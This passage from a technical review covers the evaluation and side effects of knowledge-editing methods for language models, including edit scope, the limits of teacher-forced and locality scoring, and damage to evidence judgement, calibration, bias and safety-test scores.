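After 17,000 edits, WISE answered reworded questions no better than the unedited model and unrelated ones considerably worse. It had left answers to unrelated questions almost unchanged after 1,000 edits, but that result did not hold in the longer test, which used a different set of unrelated questions. UltraEdit kept most of its edits even at 500,000, though it lost about ten points between 17,000 and 500,000 edits. It scored 35.6 percent on questions with several steps, which shows that the edited model failed to use many of the new facts in its reasoning.

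### A memory built into the model

Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a component that might suit editing better. Alongside the usual layers, they store learned vectors for many short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. At each position in a text, the model looks up the n-grams that end there and adds information from their vectors to its computation. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits only these vectors.

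The lookup depends on exact words, so the scope of an edit is still a problem. "The employer of Alex" and "Alex's employer" activate different n-grams, and an edit to one may miss the other. A short n-gram such as "Alex" covers more wordings but also appears in many unrelated sentences. EngramEdit has the model write several versions of each question, finds the change δ that would produce the new answer across them, and divides δ among the n-grams that these versions activate. It penalizes changes to short or frequent n-grams more heavily.

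Suppose one question activates only a short n-gram, with a penalty of 0.04, and a longer one, with a penalty of 0.01. Minimizing

‖u₁ + u₂ − δ‖² + 0.04‖u₁‖² + 0.01‖u₂‖²

gives u₁ ≈ 0.20δ and u₂ ≈ 0.79δ. The longer n-gram takes four times as much of the change, and together they supply about 99 percent of it. The full method solves for all the facts in a batch together, so an n-gram that several facts share gets a single compromise update.

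Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, reliability was 99.5 percent and generalization 97.0 percent, while specificity fell from 86.8 to 85.2 percent. On zsRE, reliability was 97.3 percent and generalization 93.7 percent, while the share of correct answers to unrelated questions fell from 41.6 to 38.3 percent. These are among the best combined results for any editor, although they can't be compared directly with the Llama results because of the model's architecture.

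The remaining failures result from the n-gram lookup. About 2 percent of CounterFact's rewordings activated none of the n-grams that the relevant edit had changed, and these accounted for half of the failures to generalize. More than 92 percent of the new errors on unrelated questions involved n-grams that some edit had changed.

CounterFact's test may miss important spillover between facts about the same subject, because its neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects. EngramEdit changes the n-grams that end at the subject's last token. "The employer of Alex" and "the mother of Alex" both activate "of Alex", so an edit to Alex's employer could affect the answer about Alex's mother. ROME's key has the same weakness.

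### When careful routing has nothing to decide

WISE, MEMOIR and SERAC all have to decide whether an edit applies to a question. Singh (August 2026) reported in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that common tests can make this decision pointless. Singh built an editor called INLAY, which stores each answer in a table and makes the answer's words more probable as the model writes. For each question, INLAY could recite a stored answer, reason from retrieved evidence, or abstain and let the model answer from its own knowledge.

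A trained router raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the test settings, but only by undoing the mistakes of an earlier filter that blocked edits it should have applied. Singh then ran all three actions on 1,689 questions from three datasets, each in three formats, to find the best score any router could achieve. A perfect router scored 78.74 percent, the same as a fixed rule that recited the stored answer where the format allowed it and otherwise reasoned from the evidence. Abstaining gave the right answer 19 times, and each time another action did too.

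This is because every question asked for the answer after an edit, so the model's original knowledge was almost always wrong. When Singh removed the relevant edit from the table for half of the questions, a perfect router beat the fixed rule by 4.2 points. Abstaining was then the only correct action for 52 questions.

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts and zsRE's unrelated questions are cases where no edit should apply, and locality scores penalize a router that applies one. Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure this decision at all is therefore too broad. Singh's 1,689 questions left such cases out. In a separate test with 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, INLAY applied an edit only if that edit matched the question clearly better than the next candidate, and this rule raised locality from 57 to 100 percent. The result is a good reason to distrust routing gains measured only on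 edited facts.

Questions about the edited subject are a harder test of routing because they have much in common with the edit. Singh compared several editors on 100 edits from RippleEdits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about consequences that should follow from the edit and about facts that should stay the same.

| Model | Method | Should change | Should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
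| GPT-J | none | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| GPT-J | WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT-J | retrieval | 45.7 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WISE | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | retrieval | 45.3 | 40.8 |

On GPT-J, WISE updated many facts that follow from its edits, but it also damaged more than half of the answers that should have stayed the same. On Qwen, it had little effect on either. Its threshold seems too loose for GPT-J and too strict for Qwen. WISE was at some disadvantage in this test because it accumulated its edits, while most other methods started afresh each time.

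Singh found that GRACE had zero reliability on CounterFact in three models, which conflicts with its reliability of at least 93 percent in the zsRE tests above. A narrow radius cannot explain the zero reliability, because a stored key lies at distance zero from its own prompt. Differences in software or scoring are more likely causes.

### A law or a feature of the designs?

In principle, an editor could meet all three goals by recognizing exactly which questions each edit covers, then giving the new answer to those and the original answer to all others. Wang and colleagues approximated this with a version of WISE that had several side memories and always picked the right one. After 3,000 edits to Llama 2, it scored 75, 70 and 100 percent on the three goals. The real version did worse because its router chose the correct memory only about 60 percent of the time. Replaying some earlier edits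 during training raised this to nearly 88 percent.

A stricter limit applies to editors that rely on one fixed set of vectors. If a rewording lies further from an edit than an unrelated question does, no radius around the edit can include the rewording and exclude the question. Editors that change one matrix have a similar problem with nearly identical keys. These designs face the trade-off, but a different representation can relax it, as MEMOIR's masks and EngramEdit's n-grams seem to do. A fixed number of weights can also hold only so many edits before they conflict.

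Even perfect engineering would not solve the whole problem because, as Hase and colleagues argued, for many edits nobody can say which other answers should change.

### What intact abilities say about the damage

Methods that leave the original weights unchanged avoid most of the damage to general abilities. When INLAY applies no edit, the model's output is bit-for-bit identical to the original. Llama 3's scores on general tests stayed fairly stable after 20,000 edits with WISE but fell sharply with AlphaEdit. After 5,000 edits with EngramEdit, the model kept more than 96 percent of its average score on six language tasks. The largest loss was on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, perhaps because different wordings activate different edited n-grams.

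A model can therefore give thousands of new answers without losing its ability to reason or use language, so new facts alone do not cause the loss. The damage must come mostly from changing weights that the model also uses for other purposes. This fits the view that the editing tools are crude, but it does not refute the view that facts are tied to the model's wider behaviour. A side memory overrides the old fact without removing it, so its success does not show that editing could remove or rewrite that fact without side effects.

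UltraEdit is a better test because it changes the original weights. After 20,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3's scores on four general tests were almost unchanged, and one had risen. Gu and colleagues did not repeat these tests after 2 million edits, and all four require short answers or classifications. Within those limits, the result agrees with the batch-equivalent experiments, in which models also kept their general abilities after thousands of changes to shared weights.

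## What the standard tests miss

Much of the success of lifelong editors depends on how researchers score the answers. The scoring used for WISE gives the edited model the question and the correct answer so far at each step, then checks whether it predicts the next word, so the model never has to write an answer on its own. This method, called teacher forcing, is normal for training a language model, but nobody can supply the correct words when the model is in use.

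### Answers with the correct words supplied

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?", whose correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". The test asks an edited model to predict each word of this answer, supplying the correct preceding words each time. The model predicts "Beyoncé" instead of "BC" and "is" instead of "and", but it gets "Jean", "Toby" and "Gad" right, so it scores three out of five, or 60 percent. Without the correct words supplied, the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero.

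The gap widens as answers get longer. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of predicting each word correctly when all the earlier words are right. It will average 80 percent under teacher forcing, but its chance of writing a five-word answer without a mistake is only 33 percent (0.8⁵).

To test editing under more realistic conditions, Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. Each edit corrects a mistake, because they tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before editing. Common editing datasets lack this check, according to *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*

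In one alternative to the usual scoring, the prompt includes task instructions, the model writes freely until it reaches a normal stopping point, and another language model judges the answer. The usual scoring cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and gives credit for each matching word.

On QAEdit, six editing methods averaged 96.8 percent with the usual scoring and 38.5 percent with the realistic scoring after single edits to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Both figures are for the same dataset, so harder questions cannot explain the difference. Average scores across three models also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact.

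The table shows how the score falls as the scoring becomes more realistic. All figures are percentages and come from testing Llama 3 8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and "ROME" refers to the corrected version.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| with task instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
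| with free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| with a normal stopping point | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

GRACE's score dropped sharply once the prompt included instructions, probably because the extra text moved the hidden state outside the edit's narrow radius. The other four methods' scores dropped most when the model had to end its answer on its own. After an edit about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, a model gave the right name, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and then kept repeating it. Another edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Only the second output is a factual error, so the realistic scores count both factual errors and failures to stop. Failures to stop might be easier to fix, for example by including an end marker in the edit's target answer.

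Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another in each of three models. With fine-tuning, the models still gave 40.5 percent of the new answers under realistic scoring. The paper reports an average of 9.3 percent for the other methods, but that figure includes fine-tuning, and the average without it is about 3 percent. With GRACE, the models kept every unrelated answer unchanged but gave only about 2 percent of the new ones. MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts in one batch, but it still scored below 30 percent.

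These results weaken the case for editors with high scores under teacher forcing. For single zsRE edits to Llama 2, WISE's reliability was 99.9 percent with the usual scoring and 13.9 percent with realistic scoring. But the results don't apply to every editor. Ren and colleagues also let models write freely, and Llama 3.1 edited with AlphaEdit still gave most of the new answers after the full zsRE sequence.

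### How locality scores hide change

Locality is meant to detect side effects, but CounterFact's version compares only two answers. For example, one edit changes Gazi University's location from Ankara to Glasgow, and a neighbourhood prompt is about another organization in Ankara. The table gives made-up probabilities for the model's answer to that prompt.

| Answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
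|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Istanbul | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Glasgow | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| all others | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The prompt passes because Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow, but half of the total probability has moved, and the model's most likely answer is now Istanbul. If all ten neighbourhood prompts changed this way, the edit would still have a perfect locality score.

Something similar happens in real models. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 8B in one batch. They repeated this with different values of the constant that weights old knowledge, which is normally 15,000. The last column shows how often the most probable next token stayed the same after editing. All columns except the first are percentages.

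| Weight on old knowledge | Right answer beats the edit's new object | Right answer is the top choice | Top next token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 89.3 | 21.3 | 100.0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 22.2 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 23.8 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 23.4 | 76.8 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 23.0 | 74.1 |

At the normal setting, the usual locality score fell by less than two points, although the model's first choice changed on almost a quarter of the prompts. The stricter score, in the third column, rose slightly.

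On zsRE, the locality score counts correct tokens under teacher forcing. It rose from 38.5 to 43.4 percent after editing, even though the top next token stayed the same on only 43.6 percent of prompts. Liu and colleagues also split the zsRE questions by whether the unedited model knew the answer. The model scored 40.6 percent on the questions it could answer and 37.6 percent on those it could not. Because the score barely depends on whether the model knows a fact, it is a poor test of whether editing has destroyed that knowledge. Teacher forcing probably explains much of the small gap, because the later words of a name are easy to guess from the earlier ones.

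Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's most probable next tokens before and after editing. This detects more change, but some of it may be harmless, since an edited model might begin its answer with a name instead of "The" and still be right. They validated their measure by checking that it followed the strength of MEMIT's protection for old keys. That check favours any measure of change, whether or not the change is harmful.

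### Tests from the same source as the edits

Locality prompts, like the edits, are usually short factual statements about people, places and organizations. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that such prompts cannot reveal a loss of mathematical or programming ability. They used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is public, and estimated the covariance of old keys from two collections of text.

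| Text used to estimate C | Locality | Programming | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48.1 | 14.0 | 35.2 |
| OLMo-2's pretraining mixture | 45.5 | 23.8 | 48.5 |

Someone who chose between these versions by locality would pick the one that was much worse at programming and mathematics. The locality test doesn't measure these skills, and the editing method does little to protect them because its sample of old keys comes from an encyclopedia, which contains little code or arithmetic.

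Kwon and colleagues' method, MOIR, estimates C from text that the model itself generates from a random token. After 20,000 edits made in batches with AlphaEdit, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9 percent on GSM8K with this estimate and 10.9 percent with the standard estimate from Wikipedia. Most of the loss in mathematical ability with the standard estimate was therefore avoidable, which supports the view that the tools are crude.

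Ability tests, in turn, can miss changes in a model's predictions on unrelated prompts. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 and defined locality strictly, as the share of the model's original predictions on unrelated prompts that stayed the same. With UltraEdit, the average score on five ability tests fell slightly, from 62.1 to 60.8 percent, but only 6.4 percent of the predictions stayed the same. AlphaEdit preserved more predictions, 15.8 percent, but its average ability score was only 25.5 percent, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

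The usual tests also don't check whether an edited model avoids the new answer when it would be wrong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is English, then gave them the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models tended to answer "English". All nine methods they tested failed on negated prompts in all four datasets. Models edited with the statement that her language is not English also tended to answer "English". The methods did better when the model had to judge whether the new statement was true or false, but still much worse than on the usual tests.

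This failure is unsurprising because the model forms ROME's key before it reads "is not". Only later layers could treat the two prompts differently. Liu and colleagues conclude that edits create a shortcut from the name to the answer. But a small model may also handle "not" badly for facts it learned in training, so showing that editing is responsible would require testing negated prompts about those facts too.

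Because of these weaknesses, earlier findings of damage are more reliable than findings of no damage. Any damage detected by a lenient test such as CounterFact's locality score is probably real and may be larger than the score suggests, but a model that shows no damage on such a test may still have changed a good deal.

### Controls for a study of side effects

A sound study needs at least five controls:

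- **An unedited copy of the model, given the same tests.** Many scores mean little without it. Ren and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues' study of locality all report this baseline.
- **Random weight changes of the same size.** If these do as much harm as the edits, the harm comes from disturbing the weights and not from the new facts. This control is rare.
- **The same edits in different orders.** MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute their updates by formula, so repeating a run in the same order may give exactly the same result and make it look more certain than it is. *MuEdit* (2026) compares 50 random orders of seven editing tasks, and *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which removes memorized text instead of changing facts, applies the same 100 edits in three orders.
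- **Free generation.** Yang and colleagues used it throughout. When Ren and colleagues reviewed how 14 editing methods had originally been evaluated, they found that only two, CoRE and AnyEdit, had used it to score edits.
- **Ability tests at every stage.** A test after the last edit cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden collapse. Gupta and colleagues tested their models every few edits, Ren and colleagues after 10 and 100, and the study of memorized text after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100.

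The random control needs care, because two weight changes with the same norm can have very different effects. A ROME update has rank one, so its largest singular value equals its norm. If random noise of the same norm is spread over all the weights of one of Llama 3 8B's edited matrices (4,096 rows by 14,336 columns), its largest singular value is only about 2.4 percent of its norm (1/√4,096 + 1/√14,336). The noise can therefore stretch an input by only about a fortieth as much as the ROME update can. If such noise were harmless, that would not show that the content of the edits matters. A fairer control would also match the update's rank and, ideally, its singular values.

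Anand's *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) seems to be the only one of these studies to use all five controls, with low-rank noise for the random changes. In three of its five combinations of model and method, MMLU accuracy fell to chance while edit success and locality looked normal.

Researchers also need to include questions that no edit should affect. Singh showed that a test made up only of edited facts cannot show whether an editor leaves the original answer unchanged when it should.

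### Missing evidence from real use

All of these results come from laboratory experiments. Kwon and colleagues write that deployed models increasingly rely on editing to correct facts and remove content, but they name no product. Yang and colleagues write that it is unclear how well editing works in real applications. None of the studies reports what happened when a company used a locate-and-edit method in a product, so the laboratory figures can't be compared with a rate of side effects among real users.

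Editing could do less damage in real use than in experiments. A company might make a few dozen true corrections, test the model after each one and go back to an earlier copy if something broke. Most experiments insert hundreds or thousands of facts, many of them false, and continue after the model has begun to fail. But users may also run into damage that the tests miss, because they phrase questions in more ways than a benchmark does and ask for long answers, code and calculations, which locality tests leave out.

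Researchers also usually avoid testing on the newest models because these may have seen the test data during training, according to Liu and colleagues' study of locality. Most experiments therefore use open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and some still use GPT-2 XL. Comparisons between methods on the same model are more likely to carry over to other models than exact numbers, such as how many edits a model can take before it collapses. Even those comparisons may not carry over, since AlphaEdit worked well on some of these models and ruined others.

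## Changes in judgement, confidence and safety

An edited model may do worse on a test because it has lost a skill (a loss of competence) or because it now uses the skill differently (a change in disposition). For example, a model that has become too willing to believe documents may still understand them. A crude editing tool could easily destroy a skill, so there would be better evidence that stored facts are tied to wider behaviour if correcting a few of them changed how a model treats evidence or groups of people but left its skills intact.

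### Choosing between memory and a document

Many systems retrieve documents and add them to the model's prompt. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model's answer may rely on either source. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing*, tested whether 1,000 edits change which source the model's answers rely on for unedited facts.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and edits from CounterFact. Anand collected 500 questions about subjects that appear in none of the edits, and kept the 174 that the unedited model answered confidently and correctly with three different prompt templates. Each question has two candidate answers, the one the model remembers and an alternative. For a question q and a passage c, the study computes

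M(q, c) = log P(alternative | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

Suppose the model's remembered answer for the capital of Australia is Canberra, but a passage gives it as Sydney. If the model assigns "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.1, M is the log of their ratio, log 6, or about 1.8. When a passage supports the remembered answer, Anand reverses the sign of M. The resulting score, A, is positive whenever the model assigns the higher probability to the passage's answer.

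Each question comes with four passages, one of which agrees with the model's memory. The other three assert the same alternative answer, but one presents it as a genuine update, one states it as a plain (and false) claim, and one supports it only with an unsubstantiated appeal to authority. The model should accept the update and reject the other two. Since these three passages differ only in framing, the test measures how well the model responds to signs of good evidence, and people could disagree about how much weight such signs deserve.

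The average of A was a poor summary. In a pilot with LoRA, some scores rose and others fell after 1,000 edits, and these changes partly cancelled in the average. The standard deviation of A across facts fell from 12.08 to 5.56, so the model distinguished much less between facts.

### The risk-coverage curve

A smaller spread does no harm by itself, because if every score halved, the model would still make the same choices and be most decisive about the same facts. To measure harm, Anand used a risk-coverage curve, which shows how often a system makes mistakes if it acts only on the model's most decisive answers. Anand sorted the decisions by the absolute value of A, largest first. Coverage is the share of decisions the system acts on, and risk is the error rate among them. The area under the curve is the average risk across all levels of coverage.

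The table gives a made-up example with four decisions, two of them wrong. The good ranking puts the two right decisions first. With the bad ranking, the order is wrong, right, wrong, right.

| Coverage | Risk, good ranking | Risk, bad ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| average | 21% | 67% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both columns, but only the good ranking lets the system avoid mistakes by declining to answer when the model is unsure.

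The next table shows Anand's main results after 1,000 edits. Gentle LoRA is a setting chosen for good edit success and locality. The first noise row uses a random low-rank change of the same size as the edits, and the second uses the most severe of five versions with different strengths.

| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of A, relative to before | Rise in error area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
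| none | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| noise of equal size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| severe noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | – | 0.088 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised the error area about twenty times as much as noise of equal size did. Among the quarter of decisions that were most decisive, error rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent after editing, roughly three times the rise in overall error.

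The unchanged MMLU score is weaker evidence of an intact model than it looks. All the scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of 400 questions, so 0.6275 means 251 right answers both times. Perplexity also nearly tripled. Anand replies that severe noise raised perplexity almost as much and lowered the MMLU score far more, yet raised the error area less. This is a good argument that general damage isn't the whole explanation, but severe noise still raised the error area about four-fifths as much as gentle LoRA did. Enough damage of any kind seems to impair this judgement, and editing impairs it well before the MMLU score falls.

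Gentle LoRA made the model more stubborn, with a median shift in A of −8.47, while MEMIT made it slightly more credulous, with a shift of +1.69. Noise that lowered the MMLU score by a similar amount produced most of MEMIT's shift (+1.25), so the added credulity is not specific to editing. Both editing methods made the model worse at telling reliable passages from unreliable ones. Anand describes this as a change in how the model chooses, but it could equally be described as the loss of a skill that MMLU does not test, which would make it a failure of competence.

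It is also unclear whether the content of the edits matters. In one control, Anand trained the model on the same prompts but swapped the answers between facts. After 100 edits with a more aggressive LoRA setting, the swapped answers reduced the spread of A as much as the intended ones did, so Anand treated the reduction as an effect of fine-tuning in general. After 1,000 edits, this control ruined the model, so it could not show whether content mattered. Random noise did not reproduce the harm, but this doesn't show that content matters, because random noise, unlike edits, mostly doesn't change the weights along directions that real text uses.

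### Layers, retrieval and collapse

To find where the harm came from, Anand saved MEMIT's changes to five layers and applied them in different combinations. The full update reduced the spread of A to 0.62 of its original value. Applying any one layer's change alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03, and leaving out any one layer's change restored it only to between 0.79 and 0.85. The separate reductions from the five layers add up to about 0.03, compared with 0.38 for the full update. MEMIT's design may explain part of this, because one layer's share of the change would not complete an edit either.

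Anand also tested the models in a more realistic task. The document collection contained a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question, plus 600 irrelevant documents. A retriever selected three documents for each question, and every version of the model received the same three. Accuracy fell from 0.592 before editing to 0.471 with gentle LoRA and 0.454 with MEMIT. Accuracy here doesn't depend on comparing two fixed answers, so the objection that the main measure is artificial doesn't apply to it. But all three competing documents appeared in every prompt, which would be rare in ordinary use.

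Across five edited models, a larger rise in error area was associated with lower accuracy in this task. It was harder to predict which individual questions a model would fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score A after editing predicted failures at 0.701 for gentle LoRA, compared with 0.523 for the model's confidence before editing. For MEMIT, confidence before editing was the better predictor, at 0.603 compared with 0.513 for A. The measurement can therefore show that a model has become less reliable, but it can't consistently identify the answers to distrust.

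The size of the effect is uncertain too. On Mistral 7B, gentle LoRA raised the error area by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 when Anand applied the same edits in three different orders. All three figures are far above the noise controls, but the largest is more than three times the smallest. MEMIT's results on Qwen varied less, at 0.102 and 0.107. Gentle LoRA's main result on Qwen comes from a single order. A repeat with zsRE showed a rise of 0.074, but it used only 66 questions.

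Three of the five combinations of model and method ended near chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, although edit success was still 100 percent. Qwen scored 0.2750 with AlphaEdit, and Mistral scored 0.2425 with MEMIT and 0.2125 with aggressive LoRA. These failures are losses of competence, so AlphaEdit's low accuracy in the retrieval task (0.029) does not measure how well the edited model judges evidence.

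Anand used the settings supplied with the editing software, but estimated the covariance of old keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made the two locate-and-edit methods less stable. AlphaEdit's collapse also depended on the order of the edits, with MMLU scores of 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175 in three runs. Its score was higher with larger batches, at 0.5750 with 200 facts per batch and 0.2275 with 50. This fits the evidence that damage depends on the number of separate updates as well as the number of facts.

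### Confidence in edited facts

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, studied a narrower question, whether a model's confidence in an edited fact matches how often it gets that fact right. A model that assigns its answers an average probability of 80 percent should be right about 80 percent of the time. Their score sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, then averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. Because the differences keep their signs, the result is simply

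miscalibration = average confidence − accuracy

The table shows scores in percentage points on reworded prompts for six of the ten models tested. A negative score means the model is underconfident. The IKE method puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Model | Before editing | ROME | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −3.2 | −10.4 | −7.3 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | +10.4 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
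| Llama 3 8B | −12.3 | −14.3 | −10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.8 | −8.6 | −15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.6 | −14.3 | −7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.5 | −2.1 | −19.1 |

After editing, most models shifted towards underconfidence. Models trained on human preferences tended to be overconfident before editing, so the shift sometimes offset their overconfidence, as in the chat version of Llama 2. The results for MEND were less consistent, partly because many of its edits failed.

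Edited answers can still be highly probable when the model is underconfident. After being edited with ROME, Llama 3 8B was right 98.6 percent of the time on the exact prompt used for the edit, with an average confidence of about 94 percent. On reworded prompts, it was right 69 percent of the time, with an average confidence of about 55 percent. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that edits make new answers more probable than ordinary facts.

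The scores before editing are for the old answers and the scores after editing are for the new ones, which weakens the comparison. Accuracy on these prompts also differed greatly before and after editing. Qwen2.5-7B scored zero before editing, probably because its answers were in an unexpected format, so its apparent shift is unreliable. A fairer test would compare edited facts with unedited facts that the model answers equally well.

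The shift with IKE, which does not change the model's weights, suggests that a new fact can make a model underconfident even without damage to its parameters. The model's confidence is too low for its accuracy on the edited facts, but this does not show that it has become more cautious in general. Hasegawa and colleagues give the example of a help system that answers automatically only when the model is confident enough. With an underconfident model, the system would pass correct answers to a human operator unnecessarily.

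### Bias after edits about people

Ordinary locality scores count all side effects equally, though some are more harmful than others. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 3,516 edits to people's field of work, native language, citizenship, gender or place of birth. They tested limited fine-tuning, MEND and MEMIT on GPT-J, and MEMIT on four more models.

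One test was whether editing one property changed the model's answer about another. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the right field of work, in percent.

| Edited property | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| place of birth | 22 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| gender | 24 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| citizenship | 18 | 20 | 8 | 13 |

Halevy and colleagues conclude that the model's representations of these properties are entangled. In GPT-J, gender edits did the most damage, which could reflect an association between gender and occupation. But in Llama 2, MEMIT edits to birthplace lowered accuracy by 38 points and edits to gender by 32. MEMIT's key represents the person, not the property, so any edit can be expected to damage other facts about that person. Showing bias would also require knowing which occupations the model gave instead and whether they followed stereotypes.

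A second test measured confidence in facts about other people, grouped by race, gender and region. MEMIT did the most damage to Mistral's instruction-tuned version, whose confidence fell in 10 of 30 combinations of racial group and property, 9 of 35 for region and 3 of 8 for gender. The affected groups varied with the method. MEND's citizenship edits reduced confidence about Black and East Asian citizens of African and Asian countries, whereas fine-tuning on birthplace and language reduced it most for North Americans and Europeans. These uneven losses of knowledge can have unfair consequences even if the model's attitude to a group does not change.

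The evidence from longer texts is stronger. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of passages that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits. They gave a positive rating when a flaw was more evident after the edit. The average rating for sexism was 0.51 after gender edits. After citizenship edits, the average ratings were 0.17 for xenophobia, 0.08 for unprompted religious content, 0.06 for racism and 0.05 for classism. All five increases were statistically significant, while edits to field of work produced no significant change.

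One edited model began its description of the physicist Arthur Schawlow by calling him "a female cat". This is partly a loss of competence, because the model no longer treated its subject as a person. The essence drift that led a model to describe a video game as office software is a similar failure. "Female" also often comes before the name of an animal in ordinary text, which may have influenced the error. The result is still degrading, and Halevy and colleagues point out that a transgender woman might need such an edit. Most gender edits went from male to female, and most citizenship edits went from a European country to one in Asia, Africa or the Middle East. Without as many edits in the other direction, it is hard to tell how much of the increase depends on the group named in the edit and how much on the disruption caused by editing.

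Edits can also change what a model writes about. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model before and after ROME edits, one of which concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions about its character showed almost no change, but its open-ended answers often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. The study also reports some ethical shifts. The drift looks like the "loud facts" found after single edits, in which the edited material appears in responses to unrelated prompts, so it is better evidence of interference than of new political views.

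### Truthfulness and toxicity scores

Li and colleagues included two safety tests in their study of sequential editing. TruthfulQA checks whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen checks whether it can recognize hateful statements. The researchers concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. The table shows these scores alongside MMLU scores, all in percent.

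| Model | Method | Edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | none | 0 | 30.2 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | MEMIT | 50 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | MEMIT | 100 | 24.7 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | MEND | 1,000 | 29.5 | 50.6 | 47.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | none | 0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | ROME | 20 | 38.7 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
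| Mistral 7B Instruct | ROME | 50 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 41.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | ROME | 100 | 28.3 | 52.5 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | MEMIT | 100 | 23.5 | 58.4 | 0.0 |

For Mistral, large falls in general ability accompanied the large falls in TruthfulQA, so the latter are not evidence of a separate change in safety. Several ToxiGen scores rose after 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to disruption of the model's knowledge. Models that had collapsed completely often scored exactly 43.33 or 56.67 percent. These figures add up to 100, which suggests how disruption could raise scores. Such a model probably gave every statement the same label, so its score depended only on which label that was.

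After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama 2 lost 5.5 points on TruthfulQA but only 0.3 on MMLU. The base version fell from 25.2 to 19.2 percent on TruthfulQA, below the 23 or 24 percent typical of collapsed models, so random answering is unlikely to explain the drop. The edits may have made misconceptions relatively more probable. It is doubtful that this amounts to a less truthful disposition, because the edits were themselves false statements and the base model had also become worse at mathematics by this point.

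The two tests cover little of what people usually mean by safety. Choosing a true answer and labelling a hateful statement both depend partly on knowledge, and neither test measures whether a model would refuse a harmful request. The results therefore don't support a general claim that factual edits remove a model's safety training.

### Editing moral judgements on purpose

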